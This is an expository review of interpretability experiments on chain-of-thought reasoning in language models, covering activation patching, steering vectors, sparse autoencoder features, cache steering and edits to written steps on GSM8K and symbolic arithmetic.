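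On Boolean expressions, the leakage account predicts that this test would reduce accuracy to near zero within two or three tokens. The outcome on GSM8K is harder to predict. A direction towards 20 for Janet's problem might make the model print 20, write a faulty calculation that ends in 20, or write the correct calculation and still reach 18.

Researchers have already steered yes-or-no answers in this way. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) pushed a model's states along an answer direction to flip its correct answers, and used random directions as a control. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that steering by Cox and colleagues flipped the answer in more than half of cases.

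An experimenter could also apply the direction to a changed version of the question. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained models to write out every intermediate state of a small puzzle. They edited the hidden state behind one written value and then varied the next operation. The result changed with the operation, so the edit had supplied a value to compute with rather than a finished answer. For Janet's ducks, the experimenter could build the direction from the original question, in which eggs sell at $2, and apply it to a version in which they sell at $3. A reply of 18 would suggest that the direction supplied the old answer, while 27 would show that the model had used the new price.

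Experimenters could also label states without the answer key, by whether they reproduce the chain's own final answer, right or wrong. If rotation then matched the written baseline with fewer tokens, the comparison would be fair, since both would depend on the same solution. If rotation beat the baseline, the result would also be much harder to attribute to selection.

### One direction for a whole task

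Mehrafarin and Konstas report that the effect nearly disappears when all the questions in a task share one direction. They averaged d over the questions in each task and applied the average to those same questions. Mean accuracy stayed at 46% for Llama and fell from 52% to 50% for Qwen. They conclude that each direction is specific to its question. Leakage would produce the same result on multiple-choice tasks, because an average of pushes towards A, B and C favours none of them.

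The arithmetic tasks are the exception. The shared direction raises GSM8K accuracy from 9% to 32% on Llama and from 20% to 44% on Qwen, which closes 30% and 34% of the gap to written reasoning. On multi-step arithmetic, Llama goes from 0% to 48%. An average over 1,319 questions contains almost no information about any one answer, so the gain on GSM8K must come from something the questions share. An experimenter could exclude leakage entirely by taking the vector only from other questions, as *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) does.

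The shared part may be little more than how the reply opens. *COMPASS* (2026) found that correct direct answers tended to begin with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. A reply that begins with "To" is likely to go on to explain something, whereas one that begins with "$" has to give a number next.

The researchers also trained a regressor to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, which would have removed the need for a chain and an answer key. Using the predicted directions left accuracy at the direct-answer level. If the directions contain answers, this isn't surprising, because predicting the direction would require solving the problem first. This was a first attempt, and a better regressor might improve accuracy.

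### Computed answers still come with written steps

Leakage is a poor explanation for the arithmetic results, because Llama generated intermediate steps with the vector applied, and a vector that simply contained the answer should make it print just the answer. On a question in which Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100, Llama generated "add $21 and $50" and then the sum, $71. Its direct answer had been 121. On an object-counting question, it listed nine instruments, including four separate trombones, and gave the right total, whereas its direct answer was 8 and its written chain ended in 6.

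The average lengths agree with these examples. Llama writes 39 tokens per question on GSM8K and 55 on multi-step arithmetic, which is enough for a few equations. The model seems to need them. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped Qwen2.5 models after the first step of their GSM8K chains and asked for the answer. The models could answer fewer than 5% of the questions they eventually got right, and accuracy rose gradually with each further step. Most states early in a chain therefore can't supply a finished answer, yet Mehrafarin and colleagues found that early states make the best patches.

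The position of the rotation also limits what it can contribute. Only about three layers of Llama remain above layer 29, so most of the rotated state's effect must pass through the first words of the reply, as with late patches. On Qwen, rotating towards the recovering mean works better at layer 27, which has at most one layer above it, than at layer 25 (85% against 82% on average). Repeating the rotation at every generated token cut accuracy to 6% on both models, even though the replies ran to more than a hundred tokens, so the model has to be free to continue the calculation itself.

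On arithmetic, the rotation mainly makes a model told not to show its steps begin a short and usually correct calculation. The shared direction accounts for part of this effect on GSM8K. The rest depends on the question and could be a plan, a subtotal or just a good opening phrase that the answer key helped to select. Starting an unrotated reply with the same few words would test the last possibility, as it would for patches. The token saving is also uncertain, because Mehrafarin and Konstas compare their 39 tokens with full chains of 179, not with short chains.

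## Steering a model into reasoning without asking for it

Mehrafarin and Konstas applied their shared direction to the same questions they had built it from. Other researchers find a shared vector on training questions, fix it and apply it to new ones, so the test answers can't influence it. Because such a vector is the same for every question, it can't carry a result that differs between questions, though it may trigger reasoning by making the model begin a calculation. That calculation could in principle take place in the hidden states or in the text, and researchers can tell which only from the length and content of the replies.

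### One vector for every question

Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Language Models*, built an early vector of this kind from about 300 questions. They instructed the model to answer each question "thinking step by step" or "immediately, without any elaboration", and took the average difference between the hidden states under the two instructions.

He and colleagues made a similar vector from GSM8K training questions, tuned its strength, and added it at the first generated token of a direct answer. This raised GSM8K accuracy from 24.5% to 68.4% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 8.4% to 16.2% on Gemma-3-4B, and left it at about 34.5% on Qwen3-4B. Their preferred method replaces the average difference with a direction from a sparse autoencoder.

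### Pushing a single feature

A sparse autoencoder encodes a hidden state h as a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and decodes that list into an approximation ĥ:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here φ sets most entries of z to zero. Training keeps ĥ close to h while penalising or limiting the nonzero entries. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and column k of W_dec, written w_k, is the direction of feature k in the hidden state. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable property of the text.

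To find features linked to reasoning, He and colleagues ran 1,000 GSM8K training questions with both a direct prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt. They kept the features whose average value at the first generated token differed most between the two prompts. They then steered the model with each of these features alone on held-out training questions and selected those that consistently helped. For Llama 3.1 8B they used a single feature, number 8629 at layer 19 of 32. The Qwen models needed five features and the Gemma models ten.

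To steer, they raise the feature's value before φ at the first generated token by α times its average absolute size, with α = 15 for this Llama model. Since the decoder is linear, the hidden state changes by

h ← h + (z̃_k − z_k) w_k

where z̃_k is the raised value. Pushing one feature therefore still means adding a multiple of one fixed vector, and the autoencoder's contribution is to supply its direction.

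### Accuracy together with length

He et al. compared the direct prompt and the chain-of-thought prompt, each with and without steering. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent, with the mean number of generated tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct | Steered direct | CoT | Steered CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 (17) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) | 84.1 (227) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 (12) | 88.8 (53) | 96.1 (268) | 96.5 (257) |
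| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 (14) | 60.6 (357) | 59.7 (400) | 59.6 (393) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 (32) | 60.0 (141) | 61.1 (421) | 62.5 (422) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 (6) | 74.0 (243) | 78.1 (193) | 82.8 (232) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 (5) | 70.9 (101) | 92.7 (181) | 92.8 (168) |

Steering closed between 71% and 102% of the gap, although a token limit probably lowered the written chain-of-thought baselines of the Qwen models. Every model wrote at least four times as much with steering as without it. Gemma-3-4B wrote more when steered than when told to reason step by step. Steering a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 increased its output from 66 tokens to 651, close to the 694 in its ordinary chains of thought. Its accuracy rose from 36.8% to 74.8%.

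Steering changes the response from the first word. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, the most likely openings without steering were answers or parts of answers, such as "$", "16" and "12". With steering, the most likely opening was "Let", which often begins a worked solution. The steered Qwen models wrote out steps even though their direct prompt included a switch that turns off reasoning mode.

If steering also started a silent calculation, accuracy should sometimes rise while replies stay short, but there is little sign of this. The average-difference vector changed neither Qwen3-4B's accuracy nor the length of its replies, which stayed at 32 tokens. The clearest exception is a logical deduction task on which the same kind of vector raised Llama's accuracy from 50.8% to 56.0% with replies of three tokens. The task appears to have only 250 questions, so the gain could be chance. A direct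 test would select the steered replies that contain no working and compare them with unsteered replies to the same questions. With only the published averages, a rise in steered accuracy to near the chain-of-thought level is evidence that the feature triggers written reasoning.

If steering only triggers reasoning, it should have no effect on a model that is already reasoning. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, steering changed accuracy by less than two points for four of the six models, but it added nearly five points for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-3-4B. He and colleagues call these gains marginal, but they are several times the standard error of about one point. Steering may also affect how a solution opens, or how reliably the reply ends in a form the scoring program accepts.

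### What the feature responds to

A feature that makes a model write at length might represent only a wordy style. To check, He and colleagues asked Llama to restate each problem in steps before answering, using words such as "First" and "Therefore" but not calculating anything in the restatement. Feature 8629 was less active under this prompt than under the direct one. Prompts such as "Think carefully before answering" activated it without mentioning steps, sometimes more strongly than the step-by-step prompt did. The feature therefore doesn't simply detect step-by-step formatting. It could still represent an intention to begin a solution, since a restatement doesn't begin one.

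The feature is less closely linked to chain-of-thought prompting than the steering results might suggest. Across 200 GSM8K questions, its highest value in the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 0.01 with the direct prompt. The standard deviation with the chain-of-thought prompt was 0.41, so many chains probably barely activated the feature. The correlation between this value and prompt type was 0.14, so prompt type explains about 2% of the variation. Strongly activating the feature can make the model start a written solution, but an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt probably does so largely by other means.

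The feature's activity was also unrelated to whether the answer was right (correlations of −0.02 and −0.06). He et al. conclude that it indicates a mode of generation, not the quality of the reasoning. *ChainSearch* (2026) draws the same distinction, since vectors that encourage reflection can improve accuracy without representing correctness.

To test whether any disturbance would have the same effect, He and colleagues steered Llama with randomly chosen features from the same layer. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 26.1% and replies averaged 29 tokens, close to the 24.5% and 17 tokens without steering. This is good evidence that the direction matters. The comparison isn't quite even, because the real feature had been selected for its performance on training questions and the random ones had not. The steering vectors may also have differed in length, since each was scaled by its feature's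 usual activity. Picking the best of an equally large set of random features on the training questions, and matching the vectors' lengths, would remove both differences.

Pushing feature 8629 lost most of its effect if the push came after the first generated token. Many direct replies end after about three tokens, so the model has often begun its answer before a later push. Pushing ten features together produced longer replies, and its effect faded more gradually as the push came later.

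The check used for patches would also work here: starting an unsteered direct reply with "Let" would show how much of the effect depends on the first word. If accuracy rose to about 73%, the feature would have contributed little beyond that word, while a much smaller rise would mean that the altered state had contributed something more.

### Suppressing features during a written chain

He and colleagues also tried the reverse, subtracting the contributions of 25 reasoning-related features at layer 29 while Qwen3-4B reasoned under a chain-of-thought prompt. They did this at every forward pass, including those over the prompt. GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the replies grew from 421 tokens to 479. On logical deduction, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8%, and the replies shrank from 458 tokens to 401. They take this as evidence that the features contribute to reliable reasoning,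 and that writing at length isn't enough to produce it.

The drop is large, but they didn't suppress random features as a control. Their random-feature test added one feature at one token in a different model, so it can't show what subtracting 25 features throughout a run does to Qwen. Removing that much from a hidden state might damage any calculation, whatever the features represent. The result therefore shows that the model depends on something in those directions, but not that the directions are specific to reasoning.

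The direct-answer baseline gives some reason to suspect broader damage. If suppression only kept the model from entering a reasoning mode, we might expect it to answer directly and score about 34.5% on GSM8K. It scored far less, and on logical deduction it scored 62.8%, below the 83.2% it gets with direct answers. Suppression seems to have harmed abilities the model has without written steps, or to have led it into long, faulty solutions that displaced correct first guesses.

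Truncation may have added to the drop on GSM8K. The replies averaged 479 tokens, so if the limit was 512 tokens, as the lengths of the ordinary chains suggest, many would have been cut off before reaching an answer. Truncation is less likely to have affected the logical deduction result, because the replies on that task became shorter.

A proper control would subtract 25 random features that are about as active as the real ones, scaled so that the subtracted vector has the same length. The experimenters would also have to tune the control's strength separately for each dataset, as He and colleagues did with the original subtraction. Testing both subtractions on a task that needs no reasoning, such as copying a sentence, would show whether they damage the model's performance in general.

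### Why an autoencoder may find cues instead of reasoning

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that a single feature represents reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describe a hidden state during reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ stands for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread evenly over many directions. A common way to enforce sparsity is to add a penalty of λ times the absolute size of each feature, which shrinks every feature by λ/2, or to zero if it was smaller than that.

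Suppose a = b = 1, λ = 0.2, and g is spread over 400 directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9. Each of the other components has a typical size of 0.05, so most fall below the threshold of 0.1 and disappear. The autoencoder keeps only about 1% of these components' total squared length, even though its features match the true directions perfectly. This simplified model doesn't describe how real autoencoders train, but it explains why a feature can separate reasoning from other text by detecting a cue.

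Ma and colleagues tested this on six open models. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted into the web text a few of the tokens each feature responds to most strongly. This alone noticeably activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro looked for counterexamples. It wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning text in ways that kept the meaning but nearly eliminated the activation. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The test is strict because the search could run for ten rounds and stopped after three counterexamples of each kind. A feature that tracks reasoning in most ordinary text could still fail it. The study also leaves open whether many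 features jointly represent reasoning.

These findings don't settle what feature 8629 represents, since He and colleagues chose their features by a different contrast and checked that those features changed the model's behaviour. But Ma and colleagues point out that steering a cue feature can also change behaviour, because it makes the cue more likely and the model then continues as it usually does after that cue. If so, a feature that only promotes "Let" could greatly improve arithmetic in a model that can finish the solution.

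### Moving features from one run to another

Features taken from a chain-of-thought run on the same question could carry something specific to that question, which a shared vector can't. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, moved such features into runs without a chain-of-thought prompt, using GSM8K problems and two models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. Their chain-of-thought prompt put three worked examples before the question, and the other prompt contained only the question. At the last token of the prompt, after layer 2, they replaced the features that differed most between the runs, decoded the result and let the model continue. They measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

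Δ log P = log P(answer, patched) − log P(answer, unpatched)

In the larger model, patching just two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 3.2 in one setting. If these are natural logarithms, the correct answer became about 25 times as likely. The model may still not give that answer, because a very small probability can remain small after a 25-fold increase. In the 70-million-parameter model, the patches had no reliable benefit and often lowered the probability of the correct answer.

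Randomly chosen features from the chain-of-thought run often worked better than those that differed most. In one example, choosing at random raised the gain in log-probability from 1.2 to 4.3. Chen and colleagues conclude that useful information is spread over many moderately active features. The result also weakens the case that the features that differed most have a special role in reasoning.

The patched features are unlikely to contain finished results. Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers, and in a Llama model of the same depth, the numbers in a sum reach the last position only at about layer 16. By layer 2, the three worked examples may only have produced features that indicate a numerical answer, which would raise the probability of many numbers, right or wrong. Measuring the probability of wrong answers as well, and patching in features from a different question, would show how much of the gain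 is specific to the problem.

### Adjusting each hidden state with a classifier

Base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, often answer without showing steps even when the prompt allows steps. In *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, Wang, Ma and Xu (2026) fit a separate change to each hidden state instead of adding one fixed vector. These changes don't require the answer to the test question, unlike Mehrafarin and Konstas's question-specific directions.

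They first train a small classifier f to distinguish hidden states in worked solutions from those in other responses. During generation, whenever f puts a state's probability of belonging to a worked solution below one half, they adjust it repeatedly:

h ← h + α ∇[log f(h) − λ d(h, h₀)] + √α × noise

The first term inside the brackets moves the state towards those found in worked solutions. The second term penalises the new state's distance d from the original state h₀, to keep the text fluent. The step size α shrinks as f approaches its target of 0.9, and the process can take 200 steps for a single state.

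Steering with the gradient of a classifier raised GSM8K accuracy from 11.32% to 17.24% on Mistral-7B and from 21.62% to 28.79% on Gemma-7B, though Wang and colleagues give 18.24% for Mistral in the preprint. An average-difference vector reached 13.42% on Mistral and 23.64% on Gemma, but the main comparison fixed the strength of all such vectors at 1. The classifier's positive examples were both correct and worked out in writing, so its gradient may reflect signs of a good solution as well as written reasoning.

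Here too, accuracy rose along with the amount of written reasoning. On Mistral, raising the classifier target from 0.5 to 0.99 increased accuracy from 13.57% to 18.45% and GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the text contained from 0.16 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison includes ordinary generation and other interventions but not chain-of-thought prompting, so it can't show how much of that prompting's benefit the method recovers.

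### Steering through the cache

An experimenter can also change the key-value cache, through which earlier tokens affect later ones. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, add vectors once, at every layer, to the cached keys and values of one prompt token. They derive the vectors from the average difference between prompts whose examples include reasoning and prompts whose examples give only answers.

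On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.3% without steering, 75.8% with steering and 77.6% with a chain-of-thought prompt. Its replies averaged 156, 297 and 175 tokens respectively across four benchmarks. The unsteered model already wrote out steps, so it scored almost as well as it did with the prompt. Steering nearly doubled the length of its replies without improving its GSM8K score. A baseline with no intervention is therefore a poor substitute for one in which the model has to answer directly.

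The method does control how a model writes. Depending on which examples the vectors were made from, a small model followed a numbered, stepwise format in 95% of its replies or argued by analogy in 90%. In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) read the cache without changing it and use it to decide whether a question needs a long chain of thought. This cut generated tokens by a factor of up to 5.7 with little loss of accuracy.

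### When a reasoning step should start

Steering a model once at the start can make it begin a solution, but a long solution also involves deciding when to check a result or try another approach. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that steering vectors can make such behaviours more or less frequent while a reasoning model writes its chain of thought.

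Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether a base model could reason better if a reasoning model determined when to steer it. They grouped the sentences in the reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds of step and trained a steering vector in the base model for each kind. The base model then wrote the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's hidden state determined which vector to add.

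Steering the base models closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between them and models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, on three sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K. Only about 5% to 12% of tokens had to be steered. For models that had learned from another model's written solutions, steering closed about 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities its base model already has, while training on another model's solutions adds new ones.

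The 76% isn't comparable with the shares for feature 8629, because its lower baseline is a base model that can write steps freely, rather than a model told to answer at once. The combined system also writes out its whole solution. It needs the reasoning model at every token, and the two models may disagree at points where the base model is about to make a mistake, which is information a vector fixed in advance can't supply.

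## Changing hidden states inside the written chain

Steering a model, or patching a state into its direct answer, mostly affects whether it starts writing steps. An experimenter can test where a model does the arithmetic once it is writing by keeping the written chain fixed and changing the hidden states beneath it. Kudo and colleagues did this with short symbolic problems. Their results suggest that models compute each result just before writing it and then rely on what they have written, although the patches also carry over some of another problem's text.

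### When each value becomes readable

A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt show the model how to reply. The model copies both equations, writes "B = 5", copies the equation for A again, and ends with "A = 1 + 5, A = 6". This problem is at Level 3 of five difficulty levels, and Qwen2.5 7B gets every Level 3 problem right when it writes the chain.

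Kudo and colleagues trained probes to read the values of A and B from the hidden states at each token. Before the chain began, the best probe for A was right 17.9% of the time and the best probe for B 50.5%. During the chain, both reached about 100%. The 17.9% probably reflects guessing, because the best probe for A scored 17.8% or 17.9% on six of the nine models tested, as we would expect if each probe just named the most common digit. B first became readable one token before the model wrote the 5, and A became readable only in the last equation.

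At Level 1, the problem states "B = 2", and the probes read B perfectly before the chain began. At Level 4, the problem includes an equation that the answer doesn't need, such as "C = 4 + 5", and no probe read C correctly more than 44% of the time. The model may not calculate values it won't use, or it may store them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

How much the model works out in advance depends on the kind of reply it is about to give. Kudo and colleagues also ran Level 3 with examples showing only the results, and with examples showing only the answer.

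| Reply shown in the examples | Task accuracy | B readable before the reply | A readable before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 100% | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| Results only ("B = 5, A = 6") | 99.5% | 69.7% | 34.8% |
| Answer only ("A = 6") | 77.8% | 69.1% | 40.8% |

The last row is the direct-answer baseline for this task. The model scores 77.8% there, so it can usually solve these problems without writing steps. It therefore seems to delay the calculation when it is going to write a full chain, even though it could often have done it sooner. The finding that the answer isn't ready in advance may not hold for other formats.

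### Patching while the text stays the same

Kudo and colleagues also patched states from one problem into another to test whether the model uses these values. For example, the target problem might be "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3" (answer 6) and the source problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4" (answer 7). They replaced all the states in one equation across four neighbouring layers with the matching states from the source run. They then forced the model to keep the target problem's written chain and let it generate one token. They counted a patch as successful if that token was the source problem's value.

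The final answer depended mostly on the hidden states at the last equation in the chain that contained the necessary numbers, and hardly on the states of the problem statement. When the model was about to write the 5 in "B = 5", patching the states at the "B = 2 + 3" just before it in the chain changed the result, while patching the same equation in the problem statement had almost no effect. When the model was about to write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", only the states at "B = 5" mattered much. The model was probably reusing the 5 it had written, because if it had been adding 2 and 3 again, the states at "B = 2 + 3" should have mattered too.

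The test on "B = 5" is stronger evidence than the test on the final answer. In the example, a patch that changed only B from 4 to 6 would make the final answer 2 + 6 = 8. That matches neither the target's answer nor the source's, so the patch would count as a failure even though it had changed the calculation. This can't happen with "B = 5", because the patched equation contains everything needed to work out B. Kudo and colleagues also report how often the output stayed unchanged, which would reveal such partial effects. Outside the Qwen family, patching the problem statement had a weak effect on B.

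These results support claim (b), that the model works out each step as it writes and uses the text as memory. At least for short problems in this format, they count against claim (a), that the model has the answer before it begins. They can't test claim (c), that a hidden state only gives a signal to start, because the experimenters supplied the chain.

A little evidence supports claim (d), that hidden states can hold results that are missing or wrong in the text. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong value, the probes had often decoded the right one at an earlier token. In one case, the model wrote 0 for B after its hidden states had contained the correct value, 4. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar signal in GSM8K solutions, where probes flag sums that are likely to be wrong and the model then redoes them.

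In related work on medical diagnosis, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*) inserted a detail about the patient into the prompt while keeping the chain and its internal states fixed. For the two details they tested, this changed the answer only 7% and 14% as much as having the model write a new chain with the detail in the prompt.

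### What else a patch carries

Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states carry mixed information, including features of the input text, so patching may introduce noise. The problem may be more serious than that, because the state at the "6" in "A = 1 + 6" encodes that the token is a 6, whatever the model has calculated there. Patching the whole equation therefore copies both of the source problem's numbers. In the lowest layers, where a state still mostly represents its own token, this is close to retyping the equation. The model could then add 1 and 6 in the layers above and get 7, even if no patched state contained a 7.

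The experiment therefore shows which part of the chain the answer depends on, but not whether it depends on the words there or on something the model has calculated. An experimenter can find out by patching only at words that are the same in both problems. In these chains, the "B =" just before the result is a good place, because the text is identical but the state should contain 4 in one run and 6 in the other.

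### Varying the text and the states separately

A two-by-two design can separate the influence of the hidden states from that of the written number. In Janet's problem, she has 9 eggs left to sell at $2 each. In a second version, she eats five eggs instead of three, so she has 7 left. In both runs, the experimenter supplies the words "The number of eggs left is", followed by a number, and then asks for her earnings. The hidden states for those words can come from either run, and the number after them can be 9 or 7. The table shows the expected answers when the question is Janet's original problem.

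| Written number | States from the original run (9 left) | States from the second run (7 left) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | $18 | $18 if the answer follows the text, $14 if it follows the states |
| 7 | $14 if the answer follows the text, $18 if it follows the states | $14 |

The lower left cell is an ordinary text edit, and the upper right cell is a patch with the text left alone. The lower right cell tests for a third influence, the question itself. If the model answers $18 there, it has probably gone back to the question and recalculated. Since the question always agrees with the 9, the experimenter should also run the design the other way round, with the second version as the question.

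The words under the patch must be the same in both runs because a later token can access an earlier one only through its stored keys and values. If the experimenter replaces all of these at the written number, the original number can no longer influence anything, so the answer has to follow the states. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) illustrates this in a study of how models choose numbers. The researchers altered a model's activations just before its answer and kept the first digit, a 1, the same. Swapping all the affected cache entries in the last layers reproduced the other run's continuation exactly, which they treat as a check that the method works. Swapping only the values produced about 54% of the shift, and swapping only the keys produced about 14%.

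*Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (2025) changes only the text, using a two-by-two design. It appends a proposed answer to GSM8K solutions, either unaltered or with one digit changed, and either keeps or removes the calculation before it. This can show whether a model relies on the calculation or copies the last number, but it can't separate the effect of the text from that of the hidden states, because the model recomputes its states from whatever text it receives.

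### Re-reading the text without the intervention

An intervention that changes what the model writes can affect the answer through the new text or through altered hidden states that remain in the cache. An experimenter can separate these effects by running the finished text through the model again with the intervention switched off, so that the hidden states come from the text alone.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used this method to study preferences. They had models describe two places with meaningless names, and steered the models towards positive or negative states while they described one of the places. The models then chose between the places with steering off. Re-reading the text of the descriptions alone shifted the choice, and keeping the original cache shifted it further. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects. The extra effect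 of the cache was robust in five of the seven models.

For arithmetic, the same comparison divides the gain from an intervention into two parts:

gain through the text = accuracy after re-reading − accuracy without the intervention

gain through the hidden states = accuracy with the original cache − accuracy after re-reading

He et al. raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3% by steering its hidden states. If the model still scored 70% when it re-read its steered solutions without steering, 45.5 of those 48.8 points would have come through the text. The experimenter would have to cut each solution before its last result and score both conditions from that point, because otherwise the model could copy the answer.

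Berg and Kaiser also ran a stricter version, in which the model wrote all the text without steering and was steered only while re-reading it. Any average effect then had to come from the hidden states, and the results were similar. An arithmetic version could use chains that a model wrote without steering.

Re-reading shows nothing about an undisturbed run, because the same text produces the same states apart from rounding. It becomes informative if part of the text is removed first. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to summarise each block of their reasoning and then delete the block from the cache. The cache keeps the summary's states, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block. When the researchers recomputed those states from the question and the summaries alone, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 30 competition problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%,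 although the procedure for writing each summary was the same.

The summary's states therefore seem to hold useful information that its words don't express. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the recomputed states differed from those the model had learned to use, which had access to the block. In a separate test, the researchers hid a random five-digit code in a block and trained probes on the states of the summary that followed. The probes recovered 60% to 70% of the digits, compared with 10% by chance, although the summary's text had nothing to do with the code. This shows that later states retain information from text the model has read, but not that the model calculated anything it hadn't written, since the code and the deleted reasoning had both been in the text.

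### Editing the written steps

Editing the text doesn't require access to the model's hidden states, so researchers have used it more widely. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed four tests: cutting the chain short, adding a mistake to it, rewording it, and replacing it with filler tokens. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) intervened on both the instructions and the chain to see which the answer depended on. Such studies often found that the answer depended on both the chain and the original input.

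The four tests don't always measure the same thing. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applied them across languages with different amounts of training text. On reasoning tasks, two of the three measures used suggested that models relied more on their chains in languages with less training text when the rewording test was applied, but all three suggested the opposite under the truncation test.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, a large recent test on arithmetic, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a GSM8K solution, altered in one of five ways, and had the models finish it. In one problem, Mona joins nine groups of four other players and meets three players twice, so she plays with 36 − 3 = 33 people. The altered solution begins with "9 * 4 = 15". Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy from such errors, and the loss shrank considerably as models got larger. Adding irrelevant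 remarks reduced accuracy by at most 6%. Small models lost about 10% when steps were left out and they were asked for the answer.

That 10% is surprisingly small, since *The Last Word Often Wins* found that Qwen2.5 models could rarely answer after only the first step of their chains. Aravindan and Kejriwal's test cued the models with "Therefore, the answer is:", and some may have written the missing steps after it. The length of those replies would show whether they did.

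Accuracy after an inserted error is also hard to interpret. A large model that still reaches 33 may have ignored the written 15 because its hidden states already contained 36. Or it may have noticed the error and corrected it in writing, which would mean it was using the text carefully. Counting answers of 12 (15 − 3) would directly measure how often models build on the error. The solutions also came from the dataset, so the results may differ for chains the models write themselves.

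*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) slightly changes the numbers in one step and makes the model answer immediately, before it can write a correction. The researchers then check whether the model still gives the answer it reached with its full chain. They call a step "decorative" if changing it has little effect. This label is justified only if the model would have treated the unedited step the same way as the edited one.

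### When an edit changes how the model works

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) at Brown University question that assumption in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, they gave the model a chain containing "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They then changed one number, for example the second 511 to 611, and checked whether the next result became 641. The model followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average across five kinds of step, and 21.1% of the time for the step in this example.

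Kang and colleagues argue that the model may normally use this step but stop using it when the edit makes it look wrong. If so, the 21.1% rate would not show that the model mostly ignores the step, as the usual reasoning would conclude. They tested this by controlling the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They recorded these patterns from 20 other sums, with and without an edit, and imposed them on the edited runs. They also tried subtracting a direction linked to backtracking, which they interpret as doubt.

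| Change to the chain or the model | How often the next result follows the edit |
|---|---|
| Edit the second 511 | 21.1% |
| Same edit, with attention patterns from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| Same edit, with attention patterns from unedited runs | 73.3% |
| Same edit, with the "doubt" direction subtracted at layer 12 | 56.6% |
| Edit only the first 511 | 9.4% |
| Edit both copies | 100% |

The contrast between 73.3% and 14.7% is strong evidence that the model's attention shifts when the chain contains an error. Both conditions impose patterns from other problems, so imposing a pattern can't by itself explain the difference. The contrast also suggests that in an ordinary run the model uses the number just before the plus sign. Subtracting random vectors instead of the "doubt" direction had no meaningful effect, although Kang and colleagues consider the results with the "doubt" direction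 inconclusive.

The last row of the table suggests a simpler account of what triggers the shift. When both copies of 511 become 611, the chain contains the false sum "111 + 400 = 611" and the question still gives the original numbers, yet the model continues to 641 every time. It therefore seems to use the written result when the two copies agree and another source when they don't. Kang and colleagues think this source is probably the two numbers in the question. On this account, the shift happens because the chain contradicts itself, so one of the model's own slips could have the same effect as an experimenter's edit.

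This also limits what the low rates show about ordinary reasoning. If a hidden result calculated from the question usually determined the next number, two wrong copies in the text shouldn't override it every time, so the 100% rate fits claim (b) well. The 21.1% rate shows that the model has another way to get the right number when the text is inconsistent, which is unsurprising because it may be able to do these sums without writing steps.

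When Kang and colleagues let the model keep writing after an edit, it usually repaired the chain. In a sample of 60 continuations, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of cases and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In 13.3% it finished the faulty calculation and then stated the right answer. In the remaining 10% it added a step that made the error harmless. For example, after an edit to the chain for 252 + 175, it wrote "252 + 500 - 325", which gives the correct 427. The last two patterns are hard to explain unless the model had some access to the right answer that didn't depend on the faulty steps. They also show why a correct final answer is poor evidence that a model ignored an edited step.

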